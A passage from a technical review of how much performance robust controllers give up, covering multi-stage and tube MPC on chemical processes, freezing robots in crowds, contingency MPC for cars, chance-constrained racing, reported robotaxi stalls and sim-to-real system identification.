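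Whether multi-stage MPC is worth one lost batch in 14 depends on the consequences of a violation. If breaking a limit only spoiled the batch and wasted 1.67 hours, multi-stage MPC would be worth using once about 9% of batches run without it broke a limit. If a violation overheated the reactor, the loss could be far greater than one batch, and the threshold would be much lower.

Most of the difference between the robust designs comes from how they represent later corrections. The controller with a single input sequence took 25% longer on average than multi-stage MPC, although both had the same objective and had to respect the limits in the same nine cases. The feedback rules recovered more than half of that extra time. Giving the controller more freedom would not necessarily help, because the changing rules already had 660 values to choose, compared with 540 for multi-stage MPC, and were slower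 in all nine cases. The proportional form of the rules seems to have limited their performance.

The feedback rules were at a slight disadvantage because Lucia and colleagues optimised them only for the nominal case, but they were slower in that case too. Including all nine cases in the objective improved the average only a little. Computing a plan with changing rules took 45 seconds on average and up to 183 seconds, but the controller has to act every 50 seconds. Multi-stage MPC never needed more than 1.6 seconds.

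### The loss from making every batch alike

Operators often want a plant to behave the same way even when its parameters vary. To encourage this, Lucia and colleagues added a penalty to multi-stage MPC for differences between neighbouring branches of its scenario tree. The batches became more alike but took much longer. With the heaviest penalty, the slowest batch took more than five hours, compared with 2.7 hours without the penalty.

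Without the penalty, batch times ranged from 1.43 to 2.69 hours, because the controller fed monomer quickly whenever the real parameters allowed it. The penalty discourages fast feeding because a reactor that runs ahead differs from the others, and the easiest way to make all the cases similar is to feed slowly in every one. Lucia and colleagues compare this with a driver who must follow the centre of the road equally well in all conditions and so drives very slowly, which is a poor strategy if the aim is to arrive soon.

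### Tubes, and the caution that comes from the mathematics

Tube designs have a similar weakness, because they hold the plant close to one planned path. Subramanian, Abdelsalam and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practical Design of Tube-enhanced Multi-stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, tried one on the BASF reactor. They simulated 100 batches with parameters spread evenly over the ±30% ranges and added small random disturbances at every step:

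| Design | Average batch time, hours | Batches over the safety limit | Computing time per plan, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | 3.1 | 14 | 0.07 |
| Multi-stage | 2.1 | 0 | 3.07 |
| Multi-stage with a tube | 1.96 | 0 | 0.98 |

The tube design was by far the fastest to compute, but its batches took an hour longer than the others and it still broke the safety limit in 14 of them. Subramanian and colleagues found it very difficult to tune because the real plant often moved far from the nominal path. Someone else might get better results from it, but probably not batch times close to two hours with uncertainties this large.

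The proposed design uses a tree with nine branches for the two large parameter uncertainties and a second controller for the small disturbances. The tube only has to absorb small errors, so the planned path can run close to the limits. For example, the plan keeps the safety temperature below 108 °C instead of 109 °C. A tree that also covered every disturbance would need 59,049 branches. The plain multi-stage controller used 27 and ignored most of the disturbances, which made its actions oscillate slightly and may explain why it was 7% slower. The study didn't test an unprotected controller, so its results can rank the designs but can't show how much performance each one gives up.

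The width of a tube depends on how the designer calculates it as well as on the real uncertainty. A simple calculation updates the width at each step:

next width = a × width + b

where a is the share of the old error that can remain after the correction and b is the largest new error. In the temperature example, a is ½ and b is 1, so the width approaches 2. The true error is often smaller, because the calculation assumes that every new error is as large as possible and points in the worst direction.

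Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019), in *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control*, measured how much this matters on a much simpler system, a mass on a spring with a damper. The stiffness of the spring and the strength of the damper were uncertain, and an unknown force also pushed on the mass. They took one planned path of 14 steps and calculated the tube around it in several ways:

| Method | Width at the end of the plan | Values to optimise | Constraints |
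|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape, errors checked at every corner | 0.75 | 18,173 | 18,228 |
| Flexible shape, each side moves separately | 0.83 | 266 | 1,092 |
| Fixed shape, one number for the width | 0.87 | 30 | 1,092 |
| The same, with a cruder bound on parameter errors | 2.48 | 30 | 336 |

The uncertainty is the same in all four rows, so the widest tube is more than three times as wide as the narrowest only because of the mathematics used. In the third row, a is about 0.79. Near the target position, b is about 0.20, with roughly 0.15 from the wrong parameters and 0.06 from the unknown force. The last method replaces the effect of the wrong parameters along the actual path with a looser upper bound, and the excess accumulates with each step.

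Köhler and colleagues' controller accepts a plan only if the tube's width at the end is at most 1. Under this requirement, the crudest method would reject a plan that the other three accept, and the controller would have to find a more cautious one. The third method looks like the best compromise here. Its tube is 16% wider than the narrowest, but it has 30 values to optimise instead of 18,173. The researchers warn that these trade-offs depend heavily on the problem. They compare tube widths, and a wider tube would reduce output only in a plant that operates at its limits.

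### Carbon capture, gas pipelines and a whole chemical plant

In *A Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Controller for a Post-Combustion CO2 Capture Absorber*, Patron and Ricardez-Sandoval measured how the performance lost to robustness grows with the uncertainty set. They simulated an absorber, a column in which a solvent removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust gas of a coal-fired power station. The controller adjusts the solvent flow to keep the share of carbon dioxide captured at a target. Four parameters are uncertain, and the robust design uses one input sequence for three cases, in which the parameters are all nominal, all low or all high.

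The robust and ordinary controllers were both run on a plant that matched the nominal model exactly, so the difference between them measures the performance loss directly. The loss is in squared deviations from the target, not in money. The robust controller's total was 5.7% higher when it guarded against errors of ±20%, 14.8% higher at ±30% and 29.4% higher at ±40%. Doubling the range raised the loss about fivefold. The loss in the one-state controller rose similarly. Even at ±40%, the final deviation from the target was below 0.1%, so the loss would hardly affect the plant.

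In a longer test, the flow of exhaust gas varied as it might over a day. The robust controller guarded against deviations of ±30%. Its total was 18% higher than the ordinary controller's when the model was right, but 47% lower on a plant with randomly drawn parameters. The robust controller is better on average, by the break-even formula, if such a plant turns up more than about 16% of the time. But the 47% figure comes from a single draw, in which all four parameters were above their nominal values. In shorter tests on four other plants, the robust controller averaged 14.5 and the ordinary one 14.7.

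In a gas network, the loss is the extra energy used by the compressors that keep up the pressure in the pipes. The cheapest way to run the network is to let the pressure at some customers fall to the minimum allowed, which leaves no reserve if demand is higher than expected. In *Multistage Economic MPC for Systems with a Cyclic Steady State*, Naik, Ghilardi and colleagues (2025) simulated one network with five delivery points and another with 29. The multi-stage controller planned for three demand patterns, and the actual demand varied randomly between the extremes.

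On the small network, ordinary MPC used 7.65 MWh and let the pressure fall below the minimum at four of the five delivery points. Multi-stage MPC used 7.85 MWh, or 2.6% more, and kept the pressure high enough at all five. Naik and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently compared with a run in which demand was known exactly. On the larger network, multi-stage MPC used 1.2% more energy, mostly at times of peak demand. Ordinary MPC delivered too little gas at two points on that network, so part of the difference is the energy needed to deliver the missing gas. Each result comes from a single random demand pattern, and neither shows how much energy multi-stage MPC would use if demand followed the forecast.

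The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant, based on a real one with its details disguised, that control engineers have used as a test since 1992. In *A Multi-stage Economic NMPC for the Tennessee Eastman Challenge Process*, Tătulea-Codrean, Fischer and Engell report a profit of $23,460 an hour for ordinary MPC with an exact model and $21,950 for multi-stage MPC, which is 6% less. But the multi-stage run also had a less pure feed and a faster reaction. In a separate test with ordinary MPC, changing the composition of that feed by 20% cut profit by between 29% and 37%. The 10% change in feed composition in the multi-stage run could therefore account for the whole difference, so the two figures are weak evidence of how much profit the robust controller gives up.

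A fairer comparison in the same study is between trees of two sizes. Over 15 simulated six-hour runs, the controller earned an average of $160,025 with a four-branch tree built only from the extreme values of two parameters. Adding the nominal values increased the tree to nine branches and reduced average profit by 5%, to $151,615. The controller kept to the limits about equally well with both trees, but the larger one took almost three times as long to compute. It is unclear why the nominal values lowered the profit, since they lie between the extremes and should not require extra back-off. The dollar amounts depend on a product price that Tătulea-Codrean and colleagues describe as an educated guess.

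### From simulated plants to real ones

The loss on a real plant could be larger than in these simulations. Lucia and colleagues gave their controllers the exact state of the reactor at every step, including the amount of unreacted monomer. A real controller would have to estimate some of these values from noisy measurements and would need extra back-off to allow for the estimation errors. The simulated reactor also followed the same equations as the controller's model, with only two parameters changed, but a real reactor may differ from the model in ways that no branch of the tree covers.

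But few plants now achieve the performance of an unprotected controller with an exact model, so few would lose it by adopting a robust one. According to Lucia and colleagues, industry typically sets a cautious target and relies on the controller to stay near it. A plant that runs this way already gives up some performance for protection. If its margins are as large as those of the worst-case design, switching to multi-stage MPC would shorten its batches, even though that controller is also robust.

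## When do cautious vehicles and mobile robots slow down or stop?

A cautious robot stops when its planner classifies every path ahead as unsafe. This can happen even where there is room to pass because many planners account for all the places people might go but not for people stepping aside. In a university cafeteria, an operator had to stop a robot with such a planner in 63% of runs, compared with 19% for a cooperative planner, which accounted for people making way. Part of that difference arose because the crowds were thinner during the cooperative planner's runs. On roads, keeping an escape route open can reduce performance much less than assuming the worst from the start, but the evidence comes from simulations and a few staged drives.

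A vehicle is limited largely by other people, who move and react to it, whereas the temperature limits in a process plant are fixed.

### How a robot freezes

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. When the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains how this happens.

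The robot predicts each person's path separately, for instance by assuming constant velocity plus random accelerations. The further ahead it looks, the larger the region where each person might be. The planner searches for a path that avoids all these regions. New measurements shrink them, but each new plan looks just as far ahead, so the planner again has to avoid large regions.

Suppose two people walk towards a robot down a corridor 4 metres wide, each 1 metre from the wall on their side. Each is half a metre wide and may drift sideways by up to 0.3 metres per second. After one second, the areas they could occupy are still 0.9 metres apart, which leaves enough room for a small robot. After three seconds, each person could be anywhere in a strip 2.3 metres wide, and the two strips cover the whole corridor. If the robot would meet them in three seconds, stopping is the only plan the planner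 accepts.

Better predictions seem like the obvious remedy, and they do help in thin crowds. But Trautman argues that even perfect predictions would not be enough. The planner minimises

expected cost = average of c(robot's path, people's paths) over the predicted paths

where c grows with the length of the robot's path and with collisions. If the robot knew everyone's path exactly, there would be nothing to average, but each extra person would still take up some of a fixed floor area. With enough people, no free path remains. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder can already force a detour, even if they would gladly have moved apart.

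Trautman rejects the argument's assumption that people's paths stay the same whatever the robot does, because pedestrians get through dense crowds by adjusting to each other.

### Expecting people to make way

Trautman's cooperative planner treats the robot as one more walker and predicts everyone's path together:

probability of a joint future ∝ ψ × the product of the individual predictions

For every pair of walkers and every time step, ψ contains the factor

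1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h is about the closest that pedestrians come to each other, and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two walkers are in the same place, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at three times that distance. Futures in which people collide therefore become very unlikely, and futures in which they move apart gain weight. The planner draws many sample paths for everyone, weights each combination by ψ and follows the robot's part of the most likely one.

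Trautman warns that a planner that instead assumes people will always yield to the robot would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The joint model assumes that the robot will give way too. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, the measurements eventually outweigh the assumption of cooperation, and the robot goes around them.

Trautman first tested the planner on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, the planners got the start and goal of a real pedestrian who had crossed the crowd. Averages and medians from the ten runs are below, in pixels, with 13 pixels roughly the width of a person:

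| Walker | Average path length | Average closest approach | Median closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrian | 378 | 20.9 | 15 |
| Cooperative planner | 370 | 22.6 | 21.5 |
| Planner that ignores cooperation | 403 | 28.3 | 22.5 |

The planner that ignored cooperation took the longer path in all ten runs, by 9% on average. Its average clearance was larger mostly because of two runs in which it stayed at least 65 pixels from everyone, and in one of these the real pedestrian had almost as much room. Its median clearance was almost the same as the cooperative planner's, and in two runs it passed within 8 and 11 pixels of someone, so most of the extra distance added little safety.

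The test favours the cooperative planner, though. The people in the recording couldn't react to a robot, but gaps in the crowd had already opened for the pedestrian whose route the planners were copying. A planner that predicted those gaps was bound to do well.

### A robot in a lunchtime crowd

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, then tested the planners among real people. A wheeled robot about as tall as a child had to cross 6 metres of a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. The team collected 488 runs over about three months, using five kinds of control. They counted a run as unsafe, and the operator stopped the robot, if it came within 1 metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

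The table gives unsafe runs by crowd density. One version of the cooperative planner assumed a single known destination for each person, while the other considered several, such as the pizza counter and the soda fountain. The density boundaries are approximate:

| People per square metre | Ignores cooperation | Cooperative, one destination | Cooperative, several destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinnest crowds | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
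| Up to 0.55 | 29 of 57 | 7 of 33 | 10 of 71 |
| 0.55 to 0.8 | 36 of 42 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 16 |
| Above 0.8 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 14 | 5 of 5 |
| All runs | 80 of 126 | 25 of 89 | 21 of 108 |

Trautman and colleagues conclude that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the better cooperative planner. But 46% of the noncooperative planner's runs were in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre, compared with 19% of the cooperative planner's. If the cooperative planner had faced the same mix of crowd densities and failed at its own rate at each density, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs. That is half the noncooperative planner's rate, which is still a large improvement. Neither planner was safe above 0.8 people per square metre.

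The operator's judgement could also have influenced the results. Trautman followed the robot on every run, decided when to stop it and presumably knew which planner was in control.

The robot that ignored cooperation seldom stood still. It tried to avoid the crowd by creeping along the walls, but because its steering wasn't precise enough for that, its excessive caution about people made it less safe.

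A simpler planner did freeze. It drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed, up to 0.3 metres per second, that kept its estimated collision risk below a threshold. None of its 80 runs was unsafe, but when the cafeteria averaged more than 0.55 people per square metre, it could not get through and waited for people to leave. It could not steer around anyone, which probably made the waiting worse.

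The cooperative planner that considered several destinations took about as long as human drivers at most densities, but about one in five of its runs was unsafe. The six people who drove the robot by remote control completed 85 runs without an emergency stop. The planner with a perfect safety record waited longer, but an owner who thinks a collision is far worse than a delay could reasonably prefer it.

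The planner that ignored cooperation was fairly fast in the runs it completed, because it mostly finished when the crowd had left an opening. Travel times alone would therefore not have shown the problem with ignoring cooperation.

Later planners have reduced freezing without eliminating it. *Frozone* (2020) predicts where a robot might freeze and steers it away before it gets there. Robots using it froze less often than with earlier methods, but its designers say it cannot fully prevent freezing unless people cooperate. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise concludes that robots need a model of how people and robots cooperate to avoid collisions.

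### How the worst case closes a gap in traffic

Worst-case planning can rule out a gap between cars in the same way. Suppose a 5-metre car takes 3 seconds to move into a 40-metre gap between two others, with all three travelling at 15 metres per second. If none of them changes speed, the car has 35 metres to spare.

When a car is merging, a worst-case planner might allow for the car in front braking at 6 m/s² while the car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² for 3 seconds. The front car then stops after 18.75 metres while the rear car covers 54 metres, so the gap between them shrinks to 4.75 metres. The merging car would no longer fit, so the planner rejects a gap that many drivers would take, because the rear driver might keep accelerating towards a braking car.

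A contingency plan can reopen the gap. The car starts to move towards the line while keeping a second plan ready, which is to straighten up in its own lane. Halfway through, it can see that both cars have kept their speed. In the remaining 1.5 seconds, the same worst case would take only 9 metres from the gap and leave 31. The planner can now commit to the lane change without having relaxed its assumption about what the other drivers might do. (A real planner would also have to check that it could stop behind the front car afterwards.)

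### One first action, two continuations

*Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes, 2019) builds this idea into MPC. At every step, the controller calculates a nominal plan and an emergency plan that avoids one identified hazard. Both plans must begin with the same action, so the car can still follow either one after taking it. The method resembles multi-stage MPC with a single fork after the first action.

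In a later version, Alsterda and Gerdes (2021), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems*, the controller minimises

(1 − P) × cost of the nominal plan + P × cost of the emergency plan

The setting P expresses how likely the hazard is. The emergency plan must avoid the hazard whatever P is, so a wrong guess affects efficiency but doesn't remove the escape route.

They compared it with robust MPC in a small simulation. A point moves forward one unit per step towards a barrier ten steps away. The barrier is low enough to ignore, but it may start rising at any time and could end up 1 unit above the point's path. The controller can shift the point up at any step, at a cost equal to the square of the shift. Robust MPC spreads the whole climb evenly and starts with a shift of 1/10. With N steps left, the contingency controller's first shift is

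P / (P + N − 1)

With P at 25% and ten steps left, this is 0.027, about a quarter of the robust shift. With P at 100%, the two controllers are identical.

The rules of the simulation imply the following costs:

| Controller | Barrier never rises | Barrier rises after one step | Average, with a 10% chance of rising at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MPC | 0.035 | 0.100 | 0.049 |
| Contingency, P = 0% | 0 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
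| Contingency, P = 25% | 0.004 | 0.113 | 0.033 |

Robust MPC has the lowest cost only if the barrier rises early. On average, its cost is about 50% higher than that of the contingency controller with P at 25%, which Alsterda and Gerdes found to be roughly the best setting. With P at 0%, the contingency controller doesn't move until the barrier does. Alsterda and Gerdes report that robust MPC beats this version only when the chance of the barrier rising at some point during the approach exceeds 84%, or about 17% at each step.

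The simulation favors waiting because the point can jump any distance in one step. A car has limited grip and steering speed, so a late reaction may fail altogether. The 84% figure would probably be much lower for a real vehicle.

### A car door and a patch of ice

Alsterda and Gerdes also drove a two-tonne research car at 12 metres per second past a parked car whose door might open. The door could extend 1 metre into the lane at 2 metres per second, so the car would travel 6 metres in the half second the door needed to open fully. If the door started to open when the car was 3 metres away, it could stick out only half a metre by the time the car arrived. A worst-case controller that ignored this timing would have to leave room for the full metre every time.

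With P at 25%, the car had moved about 11 centimetres from the centre of the lane when the door began to open, and then steered around the door. With P at 0%, the car held its course until the door moved, then needed the sharpest steering of any setting and reached the model's limit on how fast the wheels could turn. Higher settings moved the car further aside before the door opened.

In the 2019 experiment, an automated Volkswagen took a snow-covered left turn at 5 metres per second. The friction coefficient was 0.25 on snow and 0.10 on possible ice, so the minimum turning radius at that speed was about 10 metres on snow and 25 metres on ice. Ordinary MPC followed the centre of the lane, which worked on snow, but on polished ice the car slid past the edge of the road. Contingency MPC swung wide and turned early to make the bend gentler. The car still drifted 20 centimetres over the edge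 on ice, and on snow the wider path was unnecessary.

These experiments don't measure how much speed a car gives up for the protection, because a separate controller set the speed in advance and contingency MPC could only steer. Alsterda and colleagues suggest that slowing down might have been the simplest response to the ice. A car that always allowed for ice would have to take the same path at 63% of the speed possible on snow, according to the square-root rule that limits racing drones in bends.

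The method also protects only against hazards already identified. The researchers gave the car the door's position, size and opening speed, but a car in traffic would have to notice that someone had just parked. None of these experiments included a merge, so they don't show how many more gaps a contingency planner would accept in real traffic.

### Allowing a small chance of leaving the track

A chance constraint relaxes the worst case differently. The plan may break a limit, but only with a small probability ε:

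probability of staying within the limit ≥ 1 − ε

In the merging example, a planner with ε at 0.1% could ignore combinations of braking and accelerating that happen in fewer than one merge in a thousand. A car that merged ten times a day at exactly this risk would meet such a case about once every 100 days.

Chance constraints are useful when errors have no natural maximum. A normally distributed error can be arbitrarily large, so protecting against every possible value would require an infinite margin. Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars*, instead keep the car's predicted position away from the track edge by

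k × standard deviation of the predicted position

where a larger k allows less risk. To guarantee a 95% chance of staying on the track, k has to be 2.45. Hewing and colleagues used 1, which guarantees only 39% by their formula, though the chance of not crossing a single straight edge would be at least 84%. They also applied the margin to only the first half of each plan, to make the controller less conservative.

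They tested it on a simulated miniature race car whose parameters differed from the nominal model by up to 15%. The cautious controllers learned a correction to the model from one lap of driving, along with an estimate of how uncertain the correction was. The results below are averages over 200 one-lap runs with random disturbances. The last column is the average squared distance beyond the track limits, in thousandths:

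| Controller | Lap time, seconds | Track violations |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 9.55 | 65.11 |
| True model | 8.76 | 2.88 |
| Learned model, full | 8.80 | 0.68 |
| Learned model, simplified | 8.90 | 1.20 |

The simplified cautious controller was 7% faster than the nominal one and broke the track limits far less. The nominal controller also lost the track completely in eight runs, which Hewing and colleagues left out of its averages.

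The learned controllers were faster than the nominal controller mostly because they had a better model, not because they were cautious. The controller with the true model is the better benchmark, and the simplified learned controller was 1.6% slower than it. The full version was only 0.5% slower, but it took about 100 milliseconds per plan, and the car must receive a new command every 30 milliseconds. These losses don't isolate the effect of the chance constraint, because the controller with the true model gained some time by cutting corners. A direct test would compare the learned model with and without the safety margin.

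### Full-size racing cars

Robust controllers for larger racing cars often use tubes. In *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks* (2026), the controller tracks the tube's width as part of its plan and tightens each limit in proportion, so the later parts of the plan stay further from the track edge and leave some of the available acceleration unused. The tube widens during aggressive manoeuvres and tends to shrink when the car settles.

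By the square-root rule, holding back 10% of the sideways grip throughout a corner would slow the car by about 5%. The actual loss should be smaller, because the tube is still narrow in the part of each plan that the car carries out.

*Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) compares a controller that tightens its constraints with a nominal one in simulation, including on the Yas Marina circuit. The tightened controller slowed down to keep some tyre grip in reserve. The nominal controller overestimated the grip, broke the limits on acceleration and distance from the racing line, and often could not find a valid plan. Its speed is therefore a poor baseline for measuring how much speed the tightened controller gave up.

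Results from real racetracks are harder to interpret. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022), a Munich team's account of the Indy Autonomous Challenge, credits robust design with good performance under disturbances. But the competition compared whole cars and software systems, so its results can't show how much time the robust design gained or lost. In *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (2026), Raji, Sacco and colleagues got a full-size single-seater within 2% of the best human lap time. Their MPC switches between settings for normal driving, overtaking and recovering from a slide. The result suggests that an automated car can handle slides without giving up much speed, but it doesn't compare robust with nominal control.

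### Driverless cars that hold up traffic

A car stopped on a public road may be overcautious, broken or right to stop. Only an overcautious car would get moving sooner with smaller safety margins.

Some stalls have nothing to do with caution. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo's driverless cars ran out of charge in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 and blocked traffic. The cars had been idling in holiday gridlock, and the blockage lasted for hours, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. A less cautious planner would also have run out of charge because it would have been stuck in the same traffic.

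In other cases, it is unclear whether caution caused the stop. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars stalled in November 2026 when heavy rain flooded the city's streets. The water was up to three feet deep in places, so stopping could have been sensible, though a car stopped in a traffic lane still holds up everyone behind it. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at an intersection before calling the police. A driver in that position could not tell whether the planner had found no safe path or the software had failed.

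Waymo's cars are also sometimes not cautious enough. On 6 November 2026, one tried to pass patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a California freeway while officers cleared debris. It edged towards an opening, hesitated and rejoined the queue after officers closed the gap, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars later that month for a software update because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where people direct traffic.

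A wider safety margin might have kept the car behind the patrol cars, but it would probably also cause more needless stops elsewhere. Recognising a police roadblock would prevent the mistake without adding those stops. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) also describes how the company's cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle as it expands to 15 US cities.

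We can't tell from these incidents how much time driverless cars lose by being cautious, because news outlets report the stalls that people notice, not ordinary trips or short hesitations at junctions. To measure the loss, researchers would have to run the same cars on the same routes with different safety margins and record travel time, stops and near misses. The cafeteria experiment came close to that design for a slow robot, but there is no such comparison for any of these road incidents.

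## How much of the loss can be avoided?

Researchers have recovered much of the lost performance in several experiments, usually by measuring the system or by training the controller better. On a simulated pendulum, ten short measurement runs cut a policy's control cost by more than half. Compared with an older defence, switching among five policies on the simulated Walker robot raised return by 52% without attacks and more than doubled it under the strongest attack. But some loss remains even with perfect training, because a controller often has to act before it has enough information to identify the conditions it is operating in.

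### Four causes and their tests

A measured loss can have four causes, and each needs its own test.

Sometimes a loss is unavoidable because no policy can be best in both nominal and disturbed conditions. The direct test is to solve the robust problem exactly, as with the one-state controller from the opening section, because any loss that remains can't come from bad training. On harder problems, the unavoidable loss is whatever remains after the other causes are removed.

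Some of the loss may come from an uncertainty set that is wider than the real system's variation. This can be tested by measuring the real system, narrowing the set to match, and retraining the controller with everything else unchanged. Any performance that comes back had been lost to the extra width.

**One fixed policy for many systems.** A controller that can identify its system doesn't need to treat all systems alike. Researchers can measure the possible gain by giving the policy the true physical parameters as an extra input. A well-trained policy can't do worse with this input, since it could ignore it. The gain is the most that any method of inferring the parameters could recover.

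**Failed training.** If another policy has a higher return in both nominal and disturbed conditions, the first policy was giving up performance for nothing.

These causes can overlap. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) notes that very broad randomization can also slow training or lower final performance. Narrowing the set may therefore also fix a training problem.

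### Measuring the system first

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) tested how much performance is lost by using a wide set. A second simulated pendulum, with a mass of 2 and a length of 1.5, stood in for the real one. The learner didn't know these values, and the engineer's first guess was 1 for both.

To identify the hidden pendulum, they applied random torques, recorded its motion with noisy sensors and searched for the mass and length that best predicted that motion. They then trained a policy with SAC, either on the estimate alone or on a range around it, and ran it on the hidden pendulum. The returns are negative because they add up costs, so values closer to zero are better. Each is an average over ten seeds:

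| Measurement runs | Pendulums used in training | Return on the hidden pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First guess only | −771 |
| 0 | Everything from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 | Estimate only | About −420 |
| 10 | Estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate only | −337 |
| 50 | Estimate ±50% | About −516 |

The range from 0.3 to 3.0 includes the hidden pendulum, but the policy trained on it did barely better than the one trained on the wrong guess. After 50 measurement runs, training on a range of ±50% around the estimate, instead of on the estimate alone, lost 179 points. Even a range of ±20% lost between 18 and 35 points once any measurements were available. Part of the loss at the widest ranges may be due to failed training, because Rizvi and Tomar gave every policy the same 75,000 steps.

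The estimates didn't have to be very accurate. After 50 runs, their average error was still 0.64, down from 1.12 for the first guess. Training on the true values might have raised the return above −337.

Measurement recovers less of the loss when the first guess is already good. It gained only 29 points when the hidden mass was 1.5 and the length was 1.2, but 377 points when they were 2.5 and 2.0. In the second case, a wide range also helped when there were no measurements.

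The experiment favours measurement because two correct numbers make the simulator match the hidden pendulum exactly. A real robot also has backlash, delays and friction that no choice of mass and length can reproduce. But Rizvi and Tomar cite two earlier studies of such cases. One found that tuning the simulator for the task could work better than matching the real dynamics, and the other found that training with random forces was competitive with adapting online. Similarly, training the humanoid TOCABI with random joint torques roughly doubled its simulated walking speed compared with ordinary randomization.

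Training a controller on a narrow range of variations may reduce its performance only a little. *GzDRL* (2026) trained one policy to balance a pole with a simulated drone whose mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%, and another with the nominal drone. The randomized policy averaged 398 during training, compared with 428 for the nominal one. On 1,000 test episodes with altered drones, the randomized policy scored 643 and the nominal one 440. The 7% gap in training doesn't cleanly measure the loss on the nominal drone, because the randomized policy earned its training score on altered drones.

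Identification also works on real robots, though most of the evidence is that it improves simulators. In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025), a simulated robot with default motor settings gradually fell over while the real one walked. With identified settings, the simulated robot walked much like the real one.

The motions used for measurement matter too. For a mass m with damping c, the force needed is

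force = m × acceleration + c × speed

so pushing it at constant speed reveals the damping but nothing about the mass. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) designs motions that help to separate such parameters. Policies then transferred better between simulators of two walking robots and a small drone. On a real humanoid, the Booster K1, the reported gain is in predicting its motion, which doesn't tell us how much walking speed the method would recover.

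### Robots that infer their physics while moving

Measurements taken before deployment can't account for a load that someone adds later. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to infer such changes from half a second of its own motion.

Training has two stages, both in simulation. First, the walking policy receives the true conditions, such as payload, friction and motor strength, as 17 numbers that a small network compresses into 8. A second network then learns to estimate those 8 numbers from the last 50 states and actions. For example, if the robot is carrying a heavy load, its legs move less than commanded, which the network can learn to recognise. Kumar and colleagues collected the data for this stage while the robot walked using the second network's own estimates, including its poor early ones, so that the network would also learn from its mistakes.

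The real robot, which weighs about 12 kg, walked on sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down stairs on a hiking trail and 80% of trials crossing piles of cement and pebbles, although its training had included no stairs or sinking ground. These success rates don't isolate the benefit of adaptation, which would require a comparison with a fixed policy trained on the same conditions. They are also weak evidence about speed, because the reward stopped increasing once the robot reached 0.35 m/s.

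In simulation, Ferede and colleagues gave the racing drones' general policy recent actions or states, or even the drone's true parameters, but it did not do clearly better. Better inference from recent motion therefore wouldn't have helped either, at least with that training. Yet a network that knew the parameters could in principle fly each drone as well as a policy trained only on that drone, and in simulation the policy trained only on the 5-inch drone earned 29% more reward on it than the general policy did. The most likely explanation is that training failed to make use of the extra inputs, possibly because the team had chosen the network's size before adding them.

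Kumar and colleagues also got unnatural gaits and poor results in simulation when they fed the motion history directly into a single policy. Training in two stages worked much better. Adaptation may therefore recover a loss only if the training method suits it.

### Predictive controllers that learn while running

Robust MPC can narrow its uncertainty set during operation by ruling out parameter values that contradict the measurements. Köhler and colleagues did this for their mass on a spring. The spring's stiffness k was known only to lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the unknown force on the mass never exceeded 0.2.

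Suppose the controller needs a force of 0.6 to hold the mass still at position 1. The spring pulls with a force of k there, and the unknown force can account for a difference of at most 0.2 between k and 0.6, so k must be between 0.4 and 0.8. Combined with the original range, this leaves 0.5 to 0.8. The tube around the planned path can now be narrower, and the plan can go closer to the limits. The controller still has the same protection, because the true stiffness stays in the set as long as the unknown force does not exceed 0.2.

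The mass had to move back and forth between two positions. With learning, the robust controller made it follow its target significantly more closely than without, and computing time rose by only about 2%. Köhler and colleagues plot the improvement but don't give a number for it. They also chose a test that favours learning, with the true stiffness and damping at a corner of the set, as far as possible from the controller's initial model. If the initial model had been right, learning could have helped only by narrowing the tube.

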